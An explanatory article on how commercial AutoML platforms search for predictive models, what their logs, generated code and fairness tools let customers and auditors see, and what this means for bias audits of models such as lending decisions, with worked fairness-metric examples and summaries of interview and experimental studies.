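# Why proprietary AutoML platforms complicate bias audits and ethical review

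## How AutoML platforms build a model and what a bias audit examines

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses software to prepare data, choose a type of predictive model and adjust its settings, which a data scientist would otherwise do by hand. Customers of a commercial AutoML platform upload a table of past cases, and the platform returns a model that predicts the outcome of new ones. Google and Microsoft sell AutoML platforms as part of their cloud businesses, while DataRobot, H2O.ai and 4Paradigm specialise in them.

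Organisations use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical care. In many of these decisions, the law forbids discrimination on protected attributes such as sex, race or age. A bias audit tests whether a model treats groups differently, measured against a stated standard. An ethical review asks whether anyone should build or use the model, and under what safeguards. Both are harder when much of the knowledge of how the model was built rests with the vendor, the company that runs the platform. The customer and any outside auditor can see the model's predictions, but they may see only part of the process that produced the model and little of the alternatives the platform tried and dropped.

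### From a table of loans to a hosted model

A hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It has a table of 60,000 past loans, one per row, with columns for income, occupation, postcode, existing debt and whether the borrower defaulted, as 5% did. The table is incomplete before anyone uploads it, because it covers only applicants the lender approved, and nobody knows whether those it rejected would have defaulted.

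The lender's staff now have a few decisions to make. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study of bias in AI services that businesses rent, lists three: supplying the dataset, selecting the column to predict (the target column) and setting a training budget, which is the maximum time the service may spend. The customer can often also choose the metric the platform uses to rank the models it trains.

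The choice of target column determines what the model learns to predict. "Default" could mean thirty days late, ninety days late or a debt the lender has written off. If one branch gave late payers an extension and another did not, a difference between branches appears in the column as a difference between borrowers. The choice of metric also matters. When 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but useless. Log loss, a score that penalises confident predictions when they turn out wrong, would serve the lender better.

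The software automates most of the remaining steps, starting with splitting the data. According to Microsoft's *Set up no-code Automated ML training for tabular data*, the instructions for its Azure service, the platform by default sets aside 10% of any table above 20,000 rows for validation, which means scoring models on data they were not trained on. For the lender, that is 6,000 loans. A group that makes up 5% of borrowers would contribute about 300 of them and, at the average default rate, about 15 defaults, too few to give more than weak evidence of how often the model gets that group's defaults wrong. For smaller tables, the platform uses cross-validation, in which it splits the data into equal parts, called folds, and trains repeatedly, each time scoring on the fold it left out. The default is ten folds below 1,000 rows and three between 1,000 and 20,000.

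Next the platform turns the raw columns into features, the numerical inputs to a model. It converts text categories into numbers and fills in missing values. In Azure the customer can adjust this step, but cannot switch it off if the table has any non-numeric column. Suppose the income field is blank mostly for people who are paid in cash, and the platform fills each blank with the average income. The model then learns from a table that gives these workers the same income, although nobody at the lender deliberately chose that. The lender can also exclude a column such as sex from training, but occupation and postcode may contain much of the same information. Microsoft still requires customers to supply an excluded column whenever they request a prediction from the finished model.

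The platform then searches for a model, a process that Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* describes component by component. The system considers two types of model, neural networks and boosted trees. Boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both types have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the depth of a tree. The system trains a candidate model for each combination it considers, keeps roughly the ten best (the exact number depends on the training budget) and cross-validates them. It then combines the results into an ensemble, a final model that pools the predictions of its members. The customer may ask for distillation, which produces a smaller version of the ensemble that runs faster and costs less. One component checks that the trained model is technically valid, another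 uploads it, and an optional last one calculates metrics on a test set. Google Cloud lists nine components and does not describe any of them as comparing groups of people.

Azure works similarly. Each trial pairs an algorithm with a set of hyperparameters. The customer may allow up to 1,000 trials, and the platform ranks the resulting models by score. The process is partly random, so two runs with identical settings can produce models with slightly different scores. An auditor who reruns the job should therefore not expect to reproduce the lender's model.

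Finally, the vendor hosts the model. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflows on Agent Platform* describes a process that takes in a database table or CSV file and produces a model on Google's platform. The lender sends each new application to that model and receives a probability of default. The lender still has to choose a cut-off, such as declining anyone whose probability exceeds 8%. This cut-off determines who gets a loan, but it is not part of the search. Moving it from 8% to 6% can widen or narrow the gap between two groups without changing the model.

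### What the search minimises

Researchers call the underlying task combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, give the standard statement of it. Written for whole pipelines, where a pipeline $p$ consists of the data preparation, the algorithm and its settings, it reads:

$$p^* \in \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(p,\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

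Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pipelines that the platform can build. For each of the $k$ folds, the platform trains the pipeline on one part of the data and measures its loss $L$, a number that grows as predictions get worse, on the part it held back. $p^*$ is the pipeline with the lowest average loss. The original CASH problem covered only the algorithm and its hyperparameters. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) explains that once data-preparation methods are added to the search space, each candidate solution is a complete pipeline.

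No term in this formula refers to groups of people. Suppose the lender's search produces two candidates. One has a log loss of 0.180 and approves men far more often than women; the other has a log loss of 0.181 and approves them at almost equal rates. The platform recommends the first, without anyone having considered whether a 0.001 reduction in log loss justifies the disparity.

The loss can also influence which candidate models get trained. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger, 2025) extends CASH to newer workflows, in which a developer may fine-tune a pre-trained model or combine several models after training. Its algorithm treats each workflow as an arm of a slot machine, with the negative of the loss as the reward. At every step, it estimates which arm is likely to yield the best score within the remaining budget and gives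 that arm the next unit of computing. A family of models that treats groups more evenly but starts with slightly worse scores would therefore get little further tuning, and its best members might never be trained. Even a complete list of the models a platform trained could then omit fairer ones it could have trained. This is an inference from how the method works, and commercial vendors may use a different method.

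Weerts and colleagues describe two ways to add fairness to the search. Constrained optimisation minimises the loss, but only among pipelines whose gap between groups stays below a chosen limit. Multi-objective optimisation looks for the Pareto set, the models that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The customer then picks a model from that set, and has to decide openly how much accuracy to give up for more equality. They favour such tools with reservations, pointing out that harm can enter at any stage of a project and that most stages lie outside the part that AutoML automates.

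### Neighbouring kinds of AI service

Much of the argument about opaque vendors concerns products that work quite differently from the lender's. Lewicki and colleagues sort commercial AI services by how much control the customer keeps. On an AutoML platform, the customer supplies the training data and some of the configuration, and gets its own model. An AI API gives customers pay-per-use access over the internet to a model the vendor has already trained, and they have little or no influence over it. The lender might use such an API to read the text on scanned payslips. A fully managed service takes over part or all of a business process, such as screening job candidates, through the vendor's own interface.

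These differences affect how much a customer can audit. The lender holds its own training table, so it can at least check the data for skewed records. Customers of an AI API usually cannot inspect the training data, and a customer of a fully managed service may not know how many models are involved. Lewicki and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and present their scheme as a first attempt at mapping a changing market.

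The term "proprietary AutoML platforms" excludes open-source packages such as TPOT and AutoKeras, which anyone can download and run, but these packages make a useful comparison. A lender that runs TPOT on its own computers performs much the same kind of search, which also has no fairness term unless the lender adds one. But the lender can read the code, record every candidate model and keep the records for as long as it likes. Any remaining difficulty in auditing its model does not come from a vendor's secrecy.

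### Measuring a gap between groups

A bias audit needs a number. Let $R=1$ stand for a favourable decision, here an approved loan, and let $G$ stand for the applicant's group. The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups' approval rates:

$$\text{DPD} = \big|P(R=1 \mid G=a) - P(R=1 \mid G=b)\big|$$

The impact ratio divides one rate by the other, with the most favoured group, $a$, in the denominator:

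$$\text{IR} = \frac{P(R=1 \mid G=b)}{P(R=1 \mid G=a)}$$

Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 400 from one and 280 from the other, for approval rates of 40% and 28%. The demographic parity difference is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, and the impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. An American auditor would probably compare the ratio with the four-fifths guideline, which treats anything below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is below that threshold.

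The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the lender had approved 92% and 80%, the difference would still be 0.12, but the ratio would be 0.87, well above the threshold. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The lender in the original example rejects 60% of one group and 72% of the other, which gives a ratio of 0.83. The same decisions look fairer when the ratio is calculated from rejections, so the definition has to specify the favourable outcome.

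The four-fifths figure has a weaker legal basis than its wide use suggests, particularly for lenders. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a federal framework for employers. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding those guidelines (Maurer, 2026, *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*), and the proposal has gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Credit has its own rules, which have also changed. Until recently, US regulators applied disparate impact to lending, under which a practice can be unlawful because it burdens one group more heavily, whatever the lender intended. The federal consumer finance regulator removed that basis for liability from its credit regulation from 21 July 2026 (Orrick, 2026, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating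 disparate-impact liability provisions*). Two civil rights and community groups sued over the change in October, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Some states, including California and Massachusetts, keep strict rules of their own (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). A lender may thus have good reason to calculate the ratio, but the 0.80 threshold is a convention borrowed from employment.

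Approval rates leave out whether the decisions were correct. A third measure, equalized odds, brings that in. Let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant would repay. Equalized odds holds when

$$P(R=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Equalized odds means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would not. If exactly 40% of one group and 28% of the other would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people, equalized odds holds, but the demographic parity difference is still 0.12 and the impact ratio is still 0.70. Weerts and colleagues note that, in general, a perfect predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity when the true rates differ between groups.

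The right measure depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Equalized odds treats them as correct, so a model can satisfy it while reproducing any past unfairness in the records. Demographic parity disregards them and requires the lender to change the existing pattern even where the records are accurate. Equalized odds is also difficult to apply in lending because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An auditor can calculate approval rates from the applications alone, but someone must estimate the missing outcomes to test for equalized odds.

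### Three reasons why a model is hard to examine

People call AutoML models "black boxes" for three separate reasons. The first is complexity. The lender's final model might combine ten boosted-tree models and neural networks, and even someone who could see every parameter could not tell why a given applicant was turned down. The second is secrecy, because the vendor may withhold its search rules, its source code or the candidate models it rejected. The third is lack of expertise. The lender may have bought the platform because it employs no data scientists, in which case no one there could interpret a full log of the search even if the vendor supplied it.

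Complexity, missing expertise and secrecy each call for a different remedy. A simpler model or better methods of explanation would help with complexity, and training or an outside specialist would make up for missing expertise. Disclosure by the vendor addresses only secrecy. The lender running open-source software on its own machines faces no vendor secrecy but still has the other two difficulties in full. So an argument that proprietary platforms in particular hinder audits has to rest on what vendors withhold, or on evidence that their products attract customers who cannot check them. Lewicki and colleagues argue that platforms give customers little information about how the search chose a model, and that customers may lack the knowledge to judge whether a service suits their purpose. How much a customer can see varies by platform.

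### What an auditor can ask for, and what a committee asks

"Access" is similarly ambiguous. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds. Query access, which the paper calls black-box access, lets an auditor send inputs to a model and look at the outputs. The auditor of the lender's model could submit a thousand applications, change the postcode in each and see how far the predicted risk moves. Model access, which the paper calls white-box access, reveals the internal parameters and structure. The auditor could then see which features the trees split on and how much weight each member of the ensemble carries. Other arrangements fall between these two, including one that lets auditors run any analysis they like on a vendor's system but not copy the model out of it.

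The third kind of access, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, is to supporting records, including training data, source code, documentation, hyperparameters and internal test results. For an AutoML model, these records also include the search log and the scores of rejected candidates. Records vary in detail, and a one-page summary of a model gives an auditor far less information than complete documentation of its training and testing.

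One kind of access does not make up for lacking another. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, an auditor who has every parameter of a model still cannot evaluate the training data without the records. The lender has the loan table and its past decisions, while the vendor has the code and perhaps the search log, so an auditor may need both companies to cooperate.

The information a bias audit needs depends on how far it goes. The simplest audit needs a set of decisions, each applicant's group, a measure and a standard to compare it with. The ratio of 0.70 above required only these, and query access or a spreadsheet of past decisions would supply most of them, provided that somebody had recorded the applicants' groups. Explaining the ratio is harder, because the cause might lie in the target column, the filled-in incomes, the model or the cut-off. It is harder still to establish whether the lender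 could have used a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. The scores of the rejected candidate models, which are supporting records, would help to answer this. It is disputed whether an auditor could answer it from outputs alone.

An ethical review mostly concerns parts of a project other than modelling. Weerts and colleagues divide a machine-learning project into five stages: understanding the problem, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. AutoML falls mainly within modelling. They list ethical review of the problem definition, which happens before anyone uploads a table, among the ways to prevent harm. A committee looking at the lender's plan might ask why the lender wants to predict default rather than how large a loan each applicant can afford. It might also ask where the data came from, whether the borrowers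 agreed to this use of it, who would hear an appeal, and who would notice if the model got worse. To answer, the lender would have to produce a statement of purpose, a history of the data and a plan for monitoring, most of which no vendor could write for it.

A good audit result therefore does not guarantee that the committee will approve a model. If the lender's model approved 30% of each group, its impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0. The committee could still reject the model if it learned that the lender had bought applicants' browsing histories and added them to the table without telling anyone.

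## What the platforms let their customers see

Customers of a commercial AutoML platform can usually see much more than their model's predictions. Several vendors provide the code that trained each candidate model, and Google keeps a log of the model search. Products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks, DataRobot and IBM differ in what they record, how long they keep it and how much work it takes to retrieve. Most of the evidence is the vendors' own documentation, much of which is undated. It describes what a product can do, not which features a given customer has switched on.

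### Google's thirty-day log

Google sells two versions of AutoML for tables on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which it called Vertex AI until April 2026. With the standard service, the customer sets options for the pipeline as a whole. The End-to-End workflow adds controls for each step.

The standard service writes the results of its search to Google's general logging system. According to Google Cloud, one entry lists the hyperparameters of every model in the final ensemble. Each tuning trial has its own entry, which describes the candidate's structure and gives its score on the objective. For boosted trees, the settings include the number of trees, their maximum depth and two penalties that discourage overly complicated models. For neural networks, they include the number and size of the hidden layers and about a dozen other choices.

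An auditor of the lender's model could learn from this log that a candidate model with 300 trees had a log loss within 0.001 of the best. The log would not show how women fared under that model, because each entry holds settings and a score but no predictions and no trained model. It also has almost nothing on data preparation, so the averages that the platform filled in for workers paid in cash would not appear. The auditor could train a new model with the same settings on the lender's table and measure the gap between groups, but would have to guess how the platform had prepared the data.

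By default, Google deletes these logs after 30 days unless the customer exports them to a database or file storage. Suppose the lender trains its model on 1 March, starts using it in April and receives its first complaint of discrimination in September. Unless somebody set up an export, Google deleted the record of the search at the end of March, before the model had turned anyone down. Google is not hiding the log, but the staff who train a model have little use for it once the model works, and the auditor who needs it may arrive months later.

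The End-to-End workflow lets customers see more. Google Cloud describes a pipeline graph in which the customer can open each step and inspect the transformed data tables and the model architectures the system evaluated. An auditor should be able to look up there what the platform did with the blank income fields. According to an older Google Cloud page, written before the name change, the workflow also outputs statistics on the dataset and the splits it used. Google keeps previous versions of each workflow available, so a customer can keep using the same one. An auditor could then rerun the same software a year later, although that would not guarantee the same model.

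### Platforms that hand over code

Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks and IBM go further and generate the code behind a model, which the customer can read, edit and rerun. People sometimes call this "glass-box" AutoML.

On Azure, the customer can pick any model that the search trained, including those it did not recommend, and open the Python script that produced it. Microsoft's *View training code for an Automated ML model* goes through such a script function by function. The script loads the table, cleans it, turns the columns into features, sets the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and trains the model. An ensemble's script has a separate function for each member. The feature-building code lists every transformation and the columns it acts on, including the imputers, which fill in missing values. The lender's auditor could find the income column there and see how the platform filled its gaps.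 Most of the code relies on open-source libraries, so a data scientist who had never used Azure could probably follow it. Running the script trains the model again and saves it as a file.

Microsoft employee shouryaj (2022) announced the general release of this feature in *Make use of the training code behind your AutomatedML model*, promising users "full transparency into how their model was trained". That description is fair for a single model but not for the search, because the script contains the chosen settings as fixed numbers and does not show why the platform tried those settings and not others. Azure also does not generate code for searches run on the customer's own machine. The button that opens the code fails when the customer's storage is behind a private network, as a lender's might be, and the user then has to download the files by hand.

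Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot documents its search plan as well as the result. *Autopilot notebooks generated to manage AutoML tasks*, from AWS's documentation for its China regions, describes three notebooks, which are documents that combine code with explanations. One covers what Autopilot found in the customer's data, and another covers the performance of the best model. The third, the candidate definition notebook, generates the candidate models. Customers can edit the preprocessing steps, the algorithms to try and the range of each hyperparameter, then run the search again. An auditor could use this notebook to check whether the platform considered a simpler kind of model.

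AWS's *Automatic Model Tuning* adds that Autopilot ranks all the models it trained and can generate a notebook for any of them. It also describes how the tuning service behind Autopilot starts with random settings and then uses the results so far to choose the next ones. The service can stop a candidate early if that candidate looks unlikely to win, and one of its strategies moves computing power towards the settings that look most promising on the metric the customer chose. Autopilot's notebooks could therefore be missing fairer models that the search stopped early or never tried.

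Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and analysing data, also generated a notebook for every trial. For a classification task like the lender's, according to Databricks' *What is AutoML?*, the customer's workspace receives only the notebook for the best trial and one about the data. The system stores the others with the records of each run, and the customer has to find and import them. This makes the rejected models harder to inspect than the recommended one, although they matter most in a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Each notebook also includes code for Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but the calculation is off by default because it uses a lot of memory.

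Databricks has since dropped the feature from its standard software. The release notes for Runtime 18.0 for Machine Learning, a now-unsupported version of the software bundle on which customers run their projects, contain the line "AutoML has been removed". Customers who saved their notebooks still have the code, which leaves them better off than those who relied on the platform to keep everything, but they may need to recreate the older software to run it.

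The release notes give no reason for this removal, and the removal of one product is weak evidence of a wider change in the market. It is still unclear whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs themselves, are replacing hosted AutoML. If they did, the customer would normally have a program it could inspect, which would remove some of the vendor's secrecy. The program alone would not show which models the agent had tried and abandoned, so somebody would still have to save that history.

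IBM's AutoAI offers a notebook for a whole experiment or for a single pipeline. IBM's *Saving an AutoAI generated notebook* explains that the experiment notebook shows each pipeline as a graph, and lets the customer compare pipelines, download selected ones and test them locally. The customer can also see which data the platform used for training and which it held back for testing. IBM's *AutoAI libraries for Python* describes further functions for reviewing and editing the data transformations. Downloading rejected pipelines is particularly useful to an auditor, who could run ten of them on the same applications, apply the lender's cut-off to each and compare the ten impact ratios, without having to guess at the transformations or retrain the models.

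### Built-in comparisons between groups

AutoAI can also calculate a version of the impact ratio. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments*, last updated in November 2024, explains that the customer names the favourable outcome, a protected attribute and the two groups to compare. The platform then reports the ratio for every pipeline on its leaderboard. By default it flags any ratio below 0.80, and it treats a ratio above 1.25 as biased in the other direction.

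The customer can also make the ratio part of the search. With the option "Accuracy and disparate impact", a pipeline's score is its accuracy if its ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11, and lower than its accuracy otherwise. This adds a term for groups, which the standard AutoML objective lacks. A pipeline with a ratio of 0.85 passes the default check but gets a reduced score in the combined search, because the two settings use different thresholds.

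Both could mislead the lender. AutoAI calculates the ratio from the predicted class, "will repay" or "will default", but the lender decides by applying an 8% cut-off to the predicted probability of default. If the model predicts "default" only when that probability exceeds 50%, as is usual, then in a population where 5% default it will predict repayment for nearly everyone in both groups. The reported ratio would be close to 1.0 even if the lender's actual decisions had a ratio of 0.70. In the combined score, the useless model that predicts repayment for everybody would keep its full 0.95 for accuracy, because its ratio is exactly 1.0.

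Automatic detection of protected attributes also has gaps. It works only in English and only on columns in the training data, so a lender that removed the sex column before uploading the table would get no ratio for sex. IBM mentions postcodes among the attributes the software detects but leaves them out of the full list further down the same page. The fairness tests do not cover time series.

Amazon has a separate SageMaker tool, Clarify, that measures bias in the data before training, in the trained model and in live predictions. Autopilot includes an explanation report that Clarify generates, but customers who want to compare groups have to run a bias analysis and specify the attribute that defines them. AWS also points to an open-source method that tunes a model for fairness as well as accuracy.

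DataRobot's *Use Scoring Code with Azure ML* explains how to move a model to Microsoft's cloud in a format called Scoring Code, which customers can download from the list of trained models or from a live deployment. An auditor with this file could run as many tests as they liked without using the vendor's servers, but would not necessarily be able to read the model or find out how the search arrived at it.

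The table compares the products. A question mark means that the documentation in the last column does not make clear whether the product has the feature, though it may well have it.

| Product | Data transformations | Candidate models | Settings of final model | Source code | Model export | Fairness metrics | Documentation and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, standard | ? | Settings and score of each trial, for 30 days by default | Yes, for each ensemble member, for 30 days by default | ? | ? | ? | Google Cloud, undated, before April 2026 |
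| Google, End-to-End | Transformed tables | Evaluated architectures | ? | ? | ? | ? | Google Cloud, undated, after April 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | In the code | Code for each model | Yes | Yes | Script saves a model file | ? | Microsoft, undated, before July 2026 |
| Amazon Autopilot | In the notebooks | Ranked list, notebook for any model | Yes | Yes | ? | Through Clarify | AWS, undated |
| Databricks, before Runtime 18.0 ML | In the notebooks | Notebook for each trial | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Databricks, undated, mentions Runtime 18.0 |
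| DataRobot | ? | ? | ? | ? | Scoring Code | ? | DataRobot, undated |
| IBM AutoAI | In the notebooks | Every pipeline | Yes | Yes | Selected pipelines | Impact ratio for each pipeline | IBM, undated; fairness metrics, November 2024 |

### A check of four tools in 2023

Vendors have an interest in describing their products favourably, so an outsider's test is useful. In *Democratise with Care*, Narayanan (2023) examined RapidMiner Studio, H2O Studio, DataRobot and Dataiku for features that would help a non-expert build a fair model. He trained models in each tool to predict credit default, using the same dataset of customers whom a Portuguese bank had telephoned to sell them products. He then noted whether each tool itself promoted fairness, helped the user notice a problem, or let the user change the relevant step.

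None of the tools asked what the model was for, checked whether the data represented different groups, or trained models with fairness as a goal. None warned the user about the limitations of the finished model. All four documented the training, but without any reference to fairness. They differed on the following points:

| Feature | RapidMiner | H2O | DataRobot | Dataiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
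| Highlights sensitive columns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lets users discover unbalanced data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shows preprocessing methods | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows how it handled missing values | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows hyperparameters | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lets users change hyperparameters | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measures fairness of the finished model | No | No | No | Yes |
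| Explains predictions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lets users download the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Dataiku had the best fairness tools, with four measures that included demographic parity and equalized odds. But users could apply them only after training, to a model that the search had selected using other criteria.

In this small study, one person looked for features in four interfaces using one dataset, and the paper gives no version numbers. The study checked whether each feature existed, not whether it worked or whether customers used it. The paper calls the tools "open source", although DataRobot is a commercial product, so it cannot be used to compare proprietary tools with open ones. The most serious limit is the selection of tools. Narayanan began with 16 and left out the platforms from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, because using them requires some knowledge of the wider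 cloud service. Those four vendors have the most detailed documentation of logs and generated code.

At least one of Narayanan's findings no longer matches the documentation. He lists DataRobot as the only one of the four platforms that did not let users download a model, but DataRobot's documentation now describes how to download Scoring Code. That page is undated, so the feature may have arrived later or he may have missed it. His finding that no tool builds fairness into training may still hold for the four he tested, but it does not hold for AutoML in general, because IBM offered this by November 2024. The remaining results are best read as describing four products as they were in 2023.

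### What users said

The fullest accounts of working with these platforms come from interviews that are now several years old. Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who used AutoML at work (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021). The interviewees rated their tools from one to five on eight qualities. Ease of use scored highest and transparency lowest.

| Type of tool | Users | Transparency |
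|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers (such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon) | 5 | 2.2 |
| Specialist commercial platforms (such as DataRobot) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Open-source software | 5 | 3.6 |
| Tools built in-house | 2 | 2.0 |

Specialist commercial platforms scored almost as well as open-source software, and tools that companies had built for themselves scored lowest, even though no outside vendor was there to withhold information. The ratings therefore don't split simply between closed commercial products and open alternatives, although each group was so small that a single answer can noticeably shift its average.

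The low rating for cloud services made sense at the time. Xin and colleagues reported that Google did not let users choose the type of model or look inside it, while Amazon already let them export code. One participant, a data scientist at a small healthcare company, had a model from a cloud provider that was supposedly 94% accurate but performed much worse when the team tried it. They spent hours opening it up, found the structure extremely hard to use and went back to building models by hand. Google's current logs and its End-to-End workflow would address part of that complaint.

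Some of the people interviewed liked not having to look inside the tools. A fixed, automatic search made models easier to compare and to hand over to a colleague. One novice found that exploring the many types of model on offer made development take longer. Another user praised a commercial platform for writing the documentation that the legal department needed. But six participants said they had gone back to building models entirely by hand for important projects, because charts of the results were not enough to justify their choice of model.

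Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 users between May and July 2022 and heard similar complaints. Platforms typically explained the result, for instance by listing the most important features, but said little about how the search had found it. Two participants called AutoML a "double black box" because it adds an opaque search to a model that is already hard to understand. The study lists both as users of in-house platforms rather than commercial ones. One user of a commercial platform said AutoML was no longer a black box because an internal tool displayed the platform's running tasks in a table.

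Some users coped by following the learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes during training, or by sampling several runs and comparing them. A software engineer in finance described checking a new credit-scoring model against the company's previous one and trusting the new scores if they were close to the old. This is a sensible way to catch technical errors but a poor test for discrimination, because a new model would pass if it treated a group as unfairly as the old one did. Customers can also have their own reasons to withhold information from outsiders. Another participant limited the detail given to clients, partly so that nobody could copy the company's idea.

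*AutoML in The Wild* and *Whither AutoML?* both recruited largely through personal contacts, and neither set out to study bias audits. *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML* (Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It reviewed 54 academic and 108 non-academic sources from 2017 to 2022, all of which mentioned a tool from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM, and identified 18 benefits and 25 limitations. Sixteen sources cited a lack of transparency. One of them was *Whither AutoML?*, so the review and that study are not independent evidence. The counts show how often people raised an issue but don't measure how serious it was.

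That literature barely mentions bias. Only one article, a non-academic one, supports the claim that AutoML tools help to address bias, and only one other supports the claim that bias remains a challenge. Three sources mention problems with regulation. The period covered ends in the year that Microsoft released its code generation to all customers, so much of the criticism describes products that have since changed.

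### How far "black box" fits

Customers of Azure and IBM, and of Databricks before the removal, can read the data transformations, settings and code behind any candidate, so "black box" describes these platforms poorly. A large ensemble is still hard to understand, but vendor secrecy is not the cause. The label fits Autopilot even less well, because its notebooks also show the search plan. The main thing customers still cannot see is how the search software makes its selections, such as why it included some algorithms for the lender's table and left out others.

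Customers of Google's standard service can see the settings, but the log does not show them the transformations or the trained candidates, and after 30 days they may have no record of the search at all. The End-to-End workflow is considerably more open. DataRobot lets customers export a model, but the evidence does not settle how much they can see of how it was built.

All of this describes what customers can see from inside their own accounts. Reading Google's log requires specific permissions, and a Databricks administrator can block the download of notebooks. An outside auditor sees these records only if the customer kept them and agrees to share them, and a rejected loan applicant has no access to the account. A platform that is transparent to the lender can therefore still be opaque to everyone else, and in that case the lender, not the vendor, decides whether to give others access.

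## Experiments on automated model search and fairness

The standard AutoML objective has no term for groups of people, so a platform can recommend a model with a large gap between groups even when it has already trained one with a smaller gap. Lewicki and colleagues checked whether this happens on a commercial platform.

### The top-ranked model and the fairest one

Researchers ran Microsoft's Azure AutoML on three public datasets common in fairness research. Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit sorts bank customers into good and bad risks. COMPAS covers defendants in one Florida county, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. For the models that Azure trained on each dataset, the researchers measured predictive performance and the demographic parity difference, using sex, race and age as the protected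 attributes. They then compared the model that Azure ranked first with the one with the smallest demographic parity difference.

These were often different models. The largest discrepancy was on German Credit, where the demographic parity difference by sex was up to 12% worse for Azure's choice than for the fairest candidate. This presumably means 12 percentage points, since the measure is one rate minus another. Lewicki and colleagues add that fairer models with only marginally lower accuracy were available. They give only the 12% as a number in the text and show the other results in a chart.

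The two models were likely to differ, because if a search trains 50 models and accuracy is unrelated to the gap, the most accurate one has a 1 in 50 chance of also being the fairest. The size of the difference and the small loss of accuracy needed to avoid it are more interesting. The size is uncertain, because German Credit has only 1,000 rows. If a tester holds back 200 applicants, about 60 of them women, a different decision for seven women moves the gap by nearly 12 points. The smallest of many measured gaps is also partly luck, so some of the advantage may disappear on new applicants. Lewicki and colleagues call their experiments a snapshot of services that can change at any time.

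### Four candidates with nearly equal accuracy

An invented example shows how such a choice arises. A lender tests four candidate models on 500 men and 500 women. In each group, 350 would repay.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Men approved | Women approved | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.4% | 78% | 62% | 0.16 |
| B | 76.2% | 76% | 66% | 0.10 |
| C | 76.0% | 79% | 61% | 0.18 |
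| D | 75.8% | 74% | 70% | 0.04 |

A platform that ranks by accuracy recommends candidate A. Candidate D makes six more errors per 1,000 decisions than A, but its gap is a quarter as large.

The models can be so close in accuracy because their errors affect different people. Candidate A rejects 79 women and 39 men who would have repaid, but it wrongly approves 39 women and 79 men, so its total number of errors is the same for both groups. Candidate D wrongly rejects 61 women and 50 men. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so this difference between the models barely affects it. Candidate C is less accurate than A and also has a larger gap, so lower accuracy does not in itself make a model more equal.

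An ordinary leaderboard would show the lender only the accuracy column. To find D, somebody has to know the applicants' sex, run all four models on the same people and compare the approval rates.

### Sixty thousand versions of one model

Ranking candidates is only one of the decisions that shape a model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, studied the others with multiverse analysis. Psychologists developed this method because researchers who analyse the same data in different but defensible ways can reach different conclusions. The analyst lists every decision and its options, runs every combination, and looks at the whole spread of results. Each combination is called a universe.

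Simson and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether people in the US have public health insurance. They used census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and treated race as the protected attribute. They varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave race, sex, both or neither out of the inputs | 4 |
| Drop certain racial groups from the training data | 5 |
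| Rescale numerical columns | 2 |
| Sort ages into bands | 4 |
| Sort incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Balance the training and test sets by outcome, race, both or neither | 4 |
| Cut-off for the final decision | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 universes. For each one, the researchers calculated the equalized odds difference. This metric compares racial groups separately among people who have coverage and people who do not. In each case it measures the gap between the two groups furthest apart, and the score is the larger of the two gaps. The score ranges from 0, for equal treatment, to 1.

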